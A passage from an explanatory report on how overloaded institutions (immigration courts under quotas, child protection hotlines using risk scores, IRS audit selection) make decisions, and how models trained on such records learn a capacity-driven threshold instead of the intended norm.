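| Women | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Judges with legal aid experience | +1.2 | +3.7 |
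| Judges who had never worked for the immigration authorities | +1.4 | +4.1 |

Latinx judges showed the largest increases, at 7 and 10 points, but the matched data included few of them, so the researchers urge caution about the in absentia figure.

The groups of judges that changed most were generally those that earlier research had found, or the researchers expected, to be more favourable to noncitizens. If the quota had affected decisions only by leaving judges short of time, Republican judges should have taken more shortcuts too. Blasingame and colleagues conclude that judges were also responding to what the administration wanted. As one former immigration judge said, "You know the boss wants removal orders, not grants".

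The two targets also favoured removal in different ways. An in absentia order takes little time and nobody can appeal it directly, so it helped a judge reach 700 cases and avoid being overturned. Judges probably felt that removal orders on the merits were less likely to be overturned than grants of relief, because the Trump administration had selected a large majority of the Board that heard appeals.

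Judges who already ordered many removals may have had less room to change, or may already have worked fast enough to meet the target. The study can't fully separate these explanations from political pressure. It also leaves out judges who retired rather than work under the quota. If those who left were the least willing to order removals, the whole system may have changed more than the remaining judges did.

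These effects are smaller than the Israeli one, but harder to interpret. Judges in the Israeli trial got more time, with no signal about which side should win, whereas the quota came from an administration that openly wanted more deportations. People could disagree about whether such a quota distorts the intended norm or expresses a new one.

The Biden administration withdrew the quotas in 2021, but the decisions judges made under them remain in the record. A model could learn from the dates of decisions that removals became more common after October 2018, but it could not learn the reason from the dates alone.

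### When an appeal fails by default

Under a quota, a judge still has to decide each case. In February 2026 the US government tried to go further by making dismissal the normal result of immigration appeals. The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) set out the change in an interim final rule, which an agency issues before considering public comments. One stated aim was to avoid adding to the Board's already large backlog.

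Under the rule, the Board would have dismissed every appeal unless a majority of its permanent members voted within ten days to hear it. NIPNLG's *BIA Interim Final Rule Explainer* (2026) says that dismissal would have followed within 15 days, and that most people would have had ten days to appeal instead of 30. Fourteen former Board members objected to what they called "near-inevitable summary dismissals", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations*.

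The dismissal provision never took effect. Five legal aid organisations sued, and on 8 March, the day before the rule was due to start, a federal court in Washington blocked both the default dismissals and the ten-day deadline, as AILA's *Federal Court Blocks Key Portions of IFR Changing BIA Appellate Procedures* (2026) reports. According to *Court Vacates Key Provisions of EOIR Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law blog post, the court blocked them because the government had not given the public the required notice and chance to comment. Other parts of the rule are in force, but the blocked provisions were still out of effect in June 2026, when Sury (2026), in *New BIA Procedural Rules*, advised lawyers on which parts applied.

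That ground concerns how the government made the rule, so the government could bring back a similar one after a proper consultation. To see how such a rule would affect the data, suppose 1,000 people appeal against removal orders and a full review would find 100 of them right. With dismissal as the default, the members vote to hear 40 appeals and allow 25 of them. The Board dismisses the other 960 without deciding whether the immigration judge made a mistake.

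In each of those 960 cases, the removal order stands and the appeal is closed, so a database with a simple field for the result would show that the appellant lost. Researchers often code appeals this way. Howell counts a dismissed appeal as a loss, and Huang divides reversals by all the appeals that a court closed, so a dismissal lowers the reversal rate just as an affirmance does. This is reasonable for measuring how often appellants win, but misleading if we take each loss as a judgment that the appeal was weak.

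In this example the success rate falls from 10% to 2.5%, although the appeals are as strong as before. A model trained on the results would learn that almost every appeal fails. It might also learn to recognise the features that catch a member's attention within ten days, which are not necessarily those that make an appeal strong.

A separate code for default dismissals would let an analyst treat those cases as undecided. But that would leave only the 40 appeals the members chose to hear, which may be very different from the rest. In absentia orders raise a similar problem, since the record shows a removal even though no judge ruled on the person's claim.

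Default dismissals would also make the immigration judges' decisions look better. If the Board had previously overturned 10% of a judge's appealed decisions, that figure could drop to 2.5% even if the judge decided cases the same way as before.

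## What do child protection workers do when reports exceed their capacity?

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The agencies can't visit every family, so workers must choose whom to investigate. They have a few minutes to decide, using the caller's account and any past records on the family. Unlike an overloaded court, which still has to dispose of each case somehow, an agency can close a report without sending anyone to look.

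Workers seem to investigate a smaller share of reports when their agency is busy, although most of the evidence is correlational. Some agencies give workers a risk score from a model trained on earlier decisions.

### From a phone call to foster care

The details vary between states, but a report usually passes through these steps:

1. A hotline worker takes the call and writes up a referral. Most callers are people such as teachers and doctors, whom the law obliges to report suspected abuse or neglect.
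2. A worker or a small team either screens the referral in, which sends it to an investigator, or screens it out.
3. The investigator visits the home and speaks to the family, usually with a limit of 60 days to finish.
4. The investigator decides whether to substantiate the allegation, which means recording that the evidence supports it.
5. The agency may offer or require services. In severe cases, a court may order the child's removal to foster care.

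A shortage of investigators can affect the second step most directly, because the agency can turn work away there. Pennsylvania law limits this by requiring an investigation of every allegation that meets the state's definition of abuse, so screeners choose only among the other referrals, which mostly concern neglect. These other referrals made up 85% of the Allegheny County referrals studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

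Load can also change who makes the decision. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, describe a large county in the western United States where a supervisor and up to three caseworkers meet for an hour to screen up to four referrals, which leaves about 15 minutes for each. If the team runs out of time on a quieter day, another team can take the remaining referrals that afternoon or the next day. On a busy day, the supervisor decides on them alone.

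### Routines that become policy

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of this kind of work in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with people directly and have wide discretion. They often start out wanting to respond to each person's needs, but large caseloads make that impossible, so they ration their service and develop routines for handling people in bulk. Lipsky argued that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out", whatever the legislature intended.

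Workers also adjust their expectations. Many come to believe that clients are getting the best service possible in the circumstances. Lipsky gives the example of a teacher who stops trying to help children learn to read, and points out that this compromise is no evidence of whether the children could have learned. Similarly, a long run of closed referrals may be poor evidence of how many of the children needed help.

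Haim and Vaithianathan also cite Lipsky's argument that agencies tend to use extra capacity to serve more people at the same quality. This is a problem for defining the intended norm as what an institution would do with enough time and staff. If Lipsky is right, hiring more workers might never produce the more careful decisions in that definition.

Arizona law required an investigation of every report that came through the hotline. But in November 2013, the head of the child welfare system disclosed that a team had been marking reports "N.I.", for "not investigated", over the previous four years. The team did this to manage a heavy workload and concentrate on the most severe cases, according to the Lincoln Daily News.

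Child protection workers set aside 6,554 reports in total. A review team appointed by the governor blamed systemic failure, a lack of accountability and bad decision-making (Associated Press, 2014). By then the state had removed nearly 400 children from homes named in the ignored reports. Most of the removals followed a later report of abuse, according to another Associated Press story (2014). The workers had therefore set aside some serious cases along with many that may have been minor.

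### Caseload and findings

Few studies measure how caseload affects an investigator's findings. *Child Welfare Worker Characteristics That Predict Service* (Lwin and Fallon, 2020) used a 2008 Canadian survey of maltreatment investigations. It found that workers with 13 or fewer cases were significantly more likely to substantiate an allegation than workers with more. No other worker characteristic, including education, training and experience, made a significant difference. The conference abstract doesn't give the size of the caseload effect.

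This could mean that busy workers miss evidence, or that they avoid findings that would create more work. But it could also reflect how managers assign cases. If they give the most serious allegations to workers with small caseloads, those workers will substantiate more often for reasons unrelated to time. Reports and substantiation rates can also rise together, as they did in Arizona. According to an independent review published by the Arizona Auditor General, reports there grew by 44% between 2010 and 2014. Investigators substantiated about 12% of reports in 2014, up from 6% to 8% before 2009.

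Suh (2025) used the reformulation of the painkiller OxyContin as a natural experiment, because it worsened the opioid epidemic more in some states and counties than in others. Maltreatment allegations rose in the more exposed places, but the rate of foster care placement did not change, and administrative spending per allegation fell. More children stayed at home and were later investigated again. These results fit the idea that agencies could not keep up. However, the epidemic probably made cases more serious as well as more numerous, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of load.

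Some evidence also comes from later in the process. After New York City reduced caseloads at the private agencies that run its foster care, children left foster care for a permanent home at a rate 9% higher than before (Wulczyn, Feldman and Huhr, *Caseload Reductions in New York City*).

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a risk score for screeners in August 2016. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates how likely a court is to remove a child from home within two years if the agency investigates. It scores every child in the household from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score. It uses data from past referrals, courts, the county jail, birth records and other public services.

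The tool is meant partly to save time. Screeners already had access to these records, but Rittenhouse and colleagues explain that screeners might not have had time to read them in detail or known how to weigh them. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the county intended the score to help with calls that gave too little information to judge the risk.

For most referrals, the score is only advice. But if it is above 17 and a child on the referral is 16 or younger, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. Investigators never see the score, so it can't directly influence their decisions.

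The model predicts removal because nobody has a complete record of which children suffered abuse. Grimon and Mills, writing about a similar tool, describe foster care placement as one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own data. Removal also follows a home visit and usually a court hearing, so it rests on far more evidence than a hotline decision. A model trained on removals may therefore be less affected by the screeners' haste than one trained to imitate their decisions.

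But removal is an official decision. A high score means that a child resembles others whom the agency and the courts removed, some of whom may have been safe at home. Other children suffered harm that nobody found, and the model counts them as not removed. Suh's results suggest that removal decisions may also depend on capacity. The agency is less likely to discover harm in families it never visits, which is part of the selective labels problem.

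The score also predicts an event up to two years away, while workers concentrate on whether a child is safe now (*AI Mismatches*, 2025). Hospital records provide a check that doesn't depend on the agency's decisions. Grimon and Mills found that the score in their study did predict later harm to children, so such scores can measure more than the agency's habits.

### Screening on busy days

*Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Load on Child Welfare Screening* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether screeners who had such a score still responded to workload. The study used 64,870 referrals, apparently from Allegheny County, where two of the authors worked. Screeners and their supervisors sent 47.6% of the referrals to an investigator.

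The share of referrals investigated was lower when the agency was busier, after adjusting for the risk score, features of the referral, the date and the individual screener. Each additional call per screener on a given day was associated with a relative fall of 2.66% in the chance of an investigation, or about 1.3 percentage points. Ten more open cases across the agency were associated with a relative fall of 0.93%, or less than half a percentage point. The number of open cases varies widely, however, and a rise of 170, about one standard deviation, would correspond to a fall of about seven percentage points.

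The risk score doesn't depend on workload, so the researchers could also see when workers departed from it. Workers did so more often when their load was unusually high or low. They tended to turn away more high-scoring referrals at busy times, and they accepted more low-scoring ones at quiet times. In a later version of the study, *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload on the Screening*, this pattern held for the number of open cases but not active investigations.

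These findings are correlations. A publicity campaign might bring in many calls about minor concerns, and the share that deserved an investigation would then fall even if workers kept the same standard. To guard against this, Tang and colleagues used the number of screeners scheduled for a shift, which changes the calls per person but shouldn't change what the calls are about, and found similar results. That assumption could be wrong, because managers might schedule more staff for days when they expect different kinds of calls. The later version describes further work on causation as unfinished.

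Tang and colleagues consider the workers' behaviour sensible because it reflects something the score leaves out. They have a point, since investigations also took longer when more were open, and accepting every borderline referral could delay help for children in greater danger. But the decision about a family may depend on how many other families the agency is dealing with that week.

### When only the morning teams could see the score

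The western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a limitation in the county's computer system, only teams that met in the morning could see the score. The researchers had about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child on one referral.

The researchers report that access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk referrals, and more likely to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation when they did act. In the analysis with the most controls, using the score was associated with a drop of about 9 percentage points in the investigation rate for low-risk referrals. This estimate is based on 6,845 observations and is at best marginally significant. The researchers found no effect on high-risk referrals, and the other effects faded over time even as more teams consulted the score.

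The study's design is weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract reports a test of whether the gap between morning and afternoon decisions changed once the tool arrived, but the authors acknowledge in their discussion that they could not make this comparison because the timestamps were unreliable. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%. Their referrals had similar average risk scores but were somewhat different kinds of reports, and the size of the gap before the launch is unknown. The unreliable timestamps would also be a problem for anyone using them to work out which decisions people had made in a hurry.

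Grimon and Mills provide stronger evidence from a randomised trial of a similar tool, with a sample of 4,681. Children whose cases went to teams that could consult the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although those teams investigated about as many families as teams that could not. The teams with the score didn't simply investigate more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that they spent less effort searching for family history and paid more attention to what had changed in the family. If so, some of the harm under the old process came from how workers used the few minutes they had, and the agency could reduce that harm without hiring more investigators.

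### Racial disparities and the critics' case

Critics have long worried that the Allegheny tool would increase racial disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues tested this by comparing referrals before and after it was introduced. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the paper's three authors, helped build the tool and disclose this in the paper. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, between referrals involving Black children and those involving White children.

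| Measure | Gap before the tool | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in, all discretionary referrals | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| Screened in, comparing similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | −6.0 |
| Child removed within three months | 3.5 | −1.7 |

The result for removals is statistically significant only at the 10% level. It comes from the more demanding test, which compared against referrals that must by law be investigated. The overall gap in screening also widened again in later years, although the improvement among the highest scores lasted.

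Part of the narrowing seems to have come from investigating more White children with high scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that this helped both groups, because screeners missed fewer serious cases. The share of referrals that workers screened out but that still led to a removal within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. This measure again treats removal as proof of maltreatment, which the researchers acknowledge may not always be true.

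*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites earlier research that seems to show the opposite. It found that decisions based on the Allegheny score alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the county never meant the score to be used alone. Both results could be correct, because workers with a score might treat families more equally than either workers or a score would alone. But the largest improvement came where the tool's default gave workers the least freedom, which is hard to explain if overrides are the main safeguard.

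Another objection is that the tool exposes poor families to more scrutiny. It draws on records of publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and a family that pays for private treatment leaves no such record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the argument that these data are largely markers of poverty. It also mentions reports of legal scrutiny over the tool's use of disability information. Critics question whether a family's use of public services should count against it at all. The tool's developers can answer that the data make its predictions more accurate, but that does not settle the question. The results on race don't settle it either, because they don't measure how the tool affected poor or disabled parents.

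### What "screened out" can mean

Suppose an agency records three referrals as screened out on the same day. The first is a neighbour's complaint about a noisy but healthy toddler, which raises no real concern. The second comes from an anonymous caller who is worried about a boy but doesn't know his surname or address, which leaves the agency with too little information. In the third, a teacher describes a child who often comes to school hungry. The team would have sent someone in a quieter week, but nobody was free to go.

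All three look the same in a database that stores only the result, as with the proposed default dismissals of immigration appeals. The entry also doesn't show whether the family got help. Grimon and Mills note that agencies sometimes offer voluntary services to families they screen out, or send the police. Other families may never learn that anyone reported them.

Agencies and lawmakers don't treat these entries as proof that a child is safe. In the county that Tang and colleagues studied, a fourth referral within two years can trigger a visit before the screening decision if nobody has yet investigated the household. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, two earlier screen-outs within a year make a new referral eligible for team review. California data support this caution. Grimon and Mills calculate from them that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had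 been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

Recording a reason for each decision would help. Arizona later gave its hotline staff a guide with a procedure for reports that lack information. The state's figures showed hotline decisions meeting its goals 88% of the time, up from 57% in 2014, according to a follow-up review by the Arizona Auditor General (2023). But a recorded reason is only useful if it is the real one, and the people involved may disagree about what that was. The head of Arizona's system said that staff had used "N.I." to cope with their workload, but officials also said that experienced investigators had decided those reports didn't merit a follow-up, according to Fronteras Desk's *Child Protective Services Says It Wrongly Ignored 6,000 Abuse Calls*.

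## What do tax audit records show about an agency short of auditors?

The U.S. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits fewer than 1% of individual tax returns each year. Like a child protection agency that screens out reports, it usually learns little about the cases it doesn't investigate. But the IRS also audits a small random sample of returns, almost line by line, to measure how much tax people fail to report. Researchers have used this sample to work out whom the agency would have audited under other selection rules, and what it would have found.

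Their results suggest that a shortage of auditors only partly explains why some groups face more audits than others. Much of the difference comes from a policy choice about which errors to look for.

### Why some audits are cheap

The IRS does most audits by letter. An examiner asks for documents on one or a few items, and the IRS generally disallows an item if it gets no adequate reply. In a field audit, an examiner usually meets the taxpayer at home or at a place of business to go through the records. Letters accounted for 85% of the roughly 626,000 audits of individuals that the IRS closed in fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* (2023).

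Many of these letters go to people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. In 2014 a family with three children could receive up to $6,143. A worker who claims for a child must be related to the child and live with them for more than half the year. An examiner can check this by asking for documents. The IRS usually withholds the refund until the audit ends.

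A business is harder to check by post because the examiner has to find out how much money came in and which expenses were genuine. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used examiners' hours and pay to calculate that an audit cost an average of $369.70 for EITC claimants with business receipts above $25,000 and $23.09 for other EITC claimants. The lower figure may be too low, because the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* gives the average length of an EITC audit as five hours, and $23 would not cover five hours of an examiner's pay.

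### Audit rates by income

Between fiscal years 2010 and 2022, IRS spending on enforcement fell by 26% after inflation. The table shows how audit rates changed, using figures from the Congressional Research Service, Elzayn and colleagues, *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), and the IRS's *Compliance presence*.

| Taxpayers | Earlier audit rate | Later audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| All individuals | 0.89% (2010) | 0.29% (2019) |
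| EITC claimants | 1.45% (2014) | 0.78% (2019) |
| Incomes of $1 million to $5 million | About 8% (2010) | 2.2% (2016), 0.9% (2021) |

People with incomes of $10 million or more still face the highest audit rate, which was 6.6% for 2021 returns. But an EITC claimant is now about as likely to face an audit as someone who earns a few million dollars.

The IRS says that limited resources forced it to concentrate on simple, cost-effective audits, such as letters to people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. The figures only partly support this. From 2010 to 2019 the audit rate fell by 66% for people earning over $5 million and by 57% for those earning under $25,000, so audits shifted somewhat towards the poor. The focus on the credit also predates the budget cuts. Elzayn and colleagues trace it to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding and the Clinton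 administration agreed to stricter enforcement.

### How the IRS chooses returns

GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes how the IRS selects returns that claim refundable credits:

1. Planners use a model of past audit results to decide how many audits of each type to open each month, given the available staff hours. They can adjust it to favour revenue, speed, a high response rate or a low "no-change rate", which is the share of audits that leave the return as it was.
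2. A system called the Dependent Database flags suspicious returns. Among other checks, it compares the children on a return with birth and custody records.
3. A scoring model ranks the flagged returns by how likely an audit is to change them. The model that the IRS used from 2009 until 2024 drew its rules from patterns in past audits.
4. The system takes returns from the top of the list until it has filled the planned workload.

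In fiscal year 2022, the Dependent Database supplied 264,577 of the responsible division's 326,850 audits. The number of examiners directly determines the cutoff, because with fewer examiners the system stops higher up its ranked list. The ranking depends on what earlier audits recorded as an error.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate it. They had about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited some 780,000. For each return, they used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the main taxpayer was Black from that person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They assumed that these three were independent within each racial group.

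They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method splits each return between the groups, so a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This mixes the groups and tends to understate the gap. The other method fits a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities and reads off the rates at 0% and 100%. It tends to overstate the gap, because a name or neighbourhood can be linked to poverty, which may affect audit risk whatever the person's race.

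Let *Y* be 1 if the IRS audited a return and 0 if not, *B* be 1 if the taxpayer is Black and 0 if not, and *b* be the estimated probability. With accurate probabilities and a very large sample, the errors are:

- the splitting method falls short of the true gap by E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)
- the straight-line method exceeds it by E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

The true gap therefore lies between the two estimates if both covariances are positive, meaning that Black taxpayers are audited more than others with the same estimated probability, and people with higher probabilities are audited more than others of the same race. The researchers tested this by matching tax returns to North Carolina's voter register, which records race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants.

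The splitting method gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else. The straight-line method gave 1.71% and 0.36%. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. GAO judged the analysis reliable for its purposes, though it noted the data on first names came from mortgage records, which may not represent people who rent. IRS researchers have also confirmed that a disparity exists.

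### Where the gap arises

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often than others do, and the IRS audits claimants over four times as often as non-claimants. Together, these differences explain only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others. Elzayn and colleagues attribute 70% to 73% of the gap to the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of other claimants. The difference was largest among unmarried men who claimed dependents, at more than four percentage points.

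The share of the gap that arises among claimants depends on the method used to divide the gap, and other reasonable methods put it between 32% and 83%. According to the Congressional Research Service, a preliminary analysis by Hertz and colleagues (2023) suggested that auditing Black and other claimants at the same rate would narrow the overall gap by as much as auditing claimants and non-claimants at the same rate.

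Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause, because software selects most EITC returns for audit and race is not an input. Black claimants tended to underpay by more, but this doesn't explain the gap, because they also faced more audits than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

### Testing other selection rules

The IRS learns the correct tax only for returns that it audits, so ordinary audit records can't show what another rule for choosing returns would have found. To avoid this selective labels problem, Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They treated the EITC claimants in this sample as the whole population and simulated rules that each picked 1.45% of them, the actual audit rate in 2014.

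Some rules relied on perfect knowledge of each taxpayer's errors, which no real agency has. Others used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to make predictions from information the IRS has before an audit.

| Returns chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Underpayment found per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
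| Largest predicted overclaim of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Largest true underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |
| Largest true overclaim of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |

Auditing the returns with the largest underpayments would reverse the disparity. The largest underpayments come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. If the agency chose returns by predicted underpayment, 93% of them would have substantial business income. These audits would cost about ten times as much as those under the credit rule but would find almost twice as much money.

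Targeting refundable credits alone produces a disparity close to the real one. When returns are selected using predicted credit errors, 33% wrongly claim a child or other dependent, compared with 4% when they are selected for the largest predicted underpayments. With perfect knowledge of credit errors, the share rises to 80%. The researchers estimate that about 27% of Black claimants made such an error, compared with 16% of others. They suggest that family structure may be part of the reason, since tax rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child.

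Minimising audits that find nothing has a less certain effect on the racial disparity. In the January 2023 version of their paper, Elzayn and colleagues listed this goal among the policies that raise audit rates for Black taxpayers. They tested it with a model that predicts whether a return contains an error, but not how large the error is. In the 2024 version, such a model increased the disparity when it predicted any underpayment but reduced it when it predicted credit overclaims, and they concluded that the goal does not explain the actual disparity. Pursuing the goal probably reduces revenue, since *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* reports that predicting the amount instead of a yes or no increases revenue and shifts audits towards taxpayers with high incomes. The cost comparison in the Elzayn paper does not test this, because it covers only rules that rank returns by dollar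 amounts.

They also tested a cap on complex cases, keeping business returns at their actual share of audits, about 4%. Under the cap, the rule that seeks the largest underpayments would select more Black claimants than without it, but fewer than the credit rule or the IRS's actual selection. At the study's average costs, auditing the same number of returns would cost about $15 million. The cap must also reduce the money found, because it excludes most of the returns the rule would otherwise choose.

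### Shortage or policy?

The capped rule best separates the two explanations. It simulates an agency that cannot do more business audits but looks for the largest underpayments it can find within that limit. If the shortage alone had produced the disparity, the simulation should show a similar disparity, but it showed a smaller one. The researchers also found comparable disparities in 2010, when the IRS audited a much larger share of returns.

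Elzayn and colleagues conclude that much of the gap among claimants comes from the decision to prioritise overclaimed credits. Congress requires the IRS to measure improper payments, but does not require it to put credit errors ahead of other unpaid tax. Hiring more auditors therefore might not remove the gap, though it would if the shortage of auditors were the only cause.

The shortage still matters. Audits chosen by the credit rule find about $177 per dollar spent, compared with $31 for those chosen by the rule that targets the largest predicted underpayments. An agency with a fixed budget that cared only about revenue could reasonably choose the cheap letters, because the same money would pay for only about a tenth as many of the more complex audits. But if the agency could spend more, an extra $121 million would find another $1.8 billion, or about $15 for each extra dollar. If examiners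 needed the longer hours they spend on research audits, the return would still be about $6. These figures count the money that audits find, and the IRS may eventually collect less.

Neither shortage nor policy explains the whole gap. When the simulation assumed perfect knowledge of credit errors, the difference between Black and other claimants was 1.1 percentage points, compared with an actual difference of about 2 points. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. Birth records lack the father's details for 54% of children listed by Black claimants and 37% of those listed by other claimants, so the IRS may more often doubt valid claims by Black fathers. When the researchers removed six unevenly distributed features from their own credit model, the disparity fell substantially and the model performed about as well as before.

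### When no reply counts as an error

IRS officials regard a low no-change rate as a sign of fairness, because it suggests that the IRS is not troubling people who filed correctly. GAO found that the IRS mainly used this rate to measure the Dependent Database's performance, and calculated it in a misleading way. If someone doesn't answer the audit letter, or answers without enough proof, the IRS withholds the refund and records a "change". Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, it closed 25% to 36% of Dependent Database audits because the taxpayer did not respond.

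Suppose the IRS audits 100 people. It confirms errors in 50 returns, clears 20 and receives no reply from 30 people. The reported no-change rate is 20%, but among the people who replied it is 29%. Some of the 30 may have been entitled to the credit but have moved or not understood the letter. As with default dismissals of immigration appeals, the record shows a loss although nobody decided whether the claim was valid.

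A scoring model trained on such results could learn to select people who don't answer letters, and a falling no-change rate would then look like progress. GAO warned that the IRS could be selecting these people disproportionately, and IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. IRS officials disputed how much this matters. They said earlier research did not suggest that many non-responders were eligible, and that the resulting overstatement of errors was similar for Black taxpayers and others.

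The division audits only by letter and mostly checks refundable credits, so the most important choices come before planning begins. Within those limits, the planners' model also appears to leave little room for choice. Officials told GAO that, with the same resources, a plan designed to protect the most revenue looks much like one designed to finish audits quickly. This similarity seems to support the view that scarcity dictates the outcome, but it doesn't cover the earlier choices.

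GAO also found older problems. Some risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. The scoring model could also give a return a lower score than another that triggered only some of the same warnings.

### New models and fewer auditors

The IRS agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, which included calculating the no-change rate without unanswered letters. It had already begun reducing letter audits aimed at refundable credits in fiscal year 2024 and had changed how it estimates where children live.

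In 2024 the IRS also introduced a new scoring model based on modern machine learning. The agency said it expected the model to reduce racial disparity, and that it was testing two further selection programmes. In trials, the new model selected largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate. However, it also selected many people whose audits ended in default, so the lower rate may partly reflect taxpayers not answering the agency's letters. In January 2025 the IRS was still planning to report the no-change rate with and without defaults, and GAO listed all six recommendations as open.

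The agency's examination and collection staff then fell from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to Treasury inspector general figures in CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*. From fiscal year 2024 to 2025, new audits of individuals fell by 30%, and audit revenue fell from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that the inspector general also pointed to the end of supplemental funding.

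Complex audits seem to be declining as well. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* reports 6,786 audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more in fiscal year 2025, and 2,264 in fiscal year 2026. The 2026 figure came out before the year ended, so the full-year decline may be smaller. If the decline continues, a model trained on these years will have few examples of how much tax the richest people leave unpaid.

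## What does a model learn when it is trained on such records?

An agency short of time acts on fewer cases than its rules would justify, and a model that imitates the agency learns this stricter standard. A simple formula shows how large the error can become once conditions change. Experiments on refugee, asylum and custody decisions show that dates, judges and procedure can help predict outcomes, but none isolates the effect of load.

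### The price of an hour

Suppose an agency must choose which cases to act on, and each action, such as an audit or an investigation, takes staff time. Case *i* has merit *mᵢ* and would take *hᵢ* hours to act on. The intended norm is to act whenever merit exceeds a threshold *c*, and the benefit of acting is *mᵢ* − *c*. The agency has *H* staff hours and wants to maximize the total benefit.

If all the cases above *c* fit into *H* hours, the agency simply applies its norm. If they don't, it should leave out the cases that offer the least benefit per hour. It can find them by charging every case a price, λ, for each hour it uses, and acting only where the benefit is greater than the charge:

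act on case *i* if *mᵢ* > *c* + λ*hᵢ*

The agency raises λ from zero until the remaining cases fit into the available hours. The final λ is the shadow price, the value of one more hour of capacity. A supervisor who tells staff to drop the weaker cases this month is doing roughly the same thing, without having to calculate λ.

For example, let merit be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with *c* at 0.5. Every case takes one hour, and the staff can handle 20% of cases. Half of all cases deserve action, but the agency acts only on the top fifth, so the threshold in its record is 0.8. The shadow price is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is also what the agency would gain from one more hour, because it would spend that hour on a case just below 0.8.

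A model trained on this record with good information about merit learns to act when merit exceeds 0.8, and it predicts every decision correctly. If the agency then lends the model to an office with ample staff, where 50% of cases deserve action, the model still selects only 20%, so it rejects 60% of the deserving cases.

| Share of cases the staff can handle | Shadow price | Best threshold | Deserving cases the office must refuse | Deserving cases the model refuses |
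|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 60% | 60% |
| 35% | 0.15 | 0.65 | 30% | 60% |
| 50% or more | 0 | 0.50 | None | 60% |

The usual way to test a model is to hold back part of the record and compare the model's predictions with it. This test would not reveal the problem here, because the held-back cases come from the same overloaded office.

Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, prove a similar result for software that selects people by risk score. The threshold in use is the higher of the one the institution prefers and the one its capacity allows. Above a critical level of capacity (50% in the paper's example), the preferred threshold applies. Below that level, changing the institution's priorities may not change the threshold.

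The researchers also ran simulations on three standard datasets, covering income, reoffending and hospital patients with diabetes. They varied how much weight the institution gave to missed cases, unnecessary interventions and differences between groups. When the institution had capacity for 25% of cases, that limit set the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 configurations. This figure depends heavily on the weights they chose. Without a capacity limit, the preferred rule in their main comparison would have selected 99% of people, so the limit was bound to affect the result.

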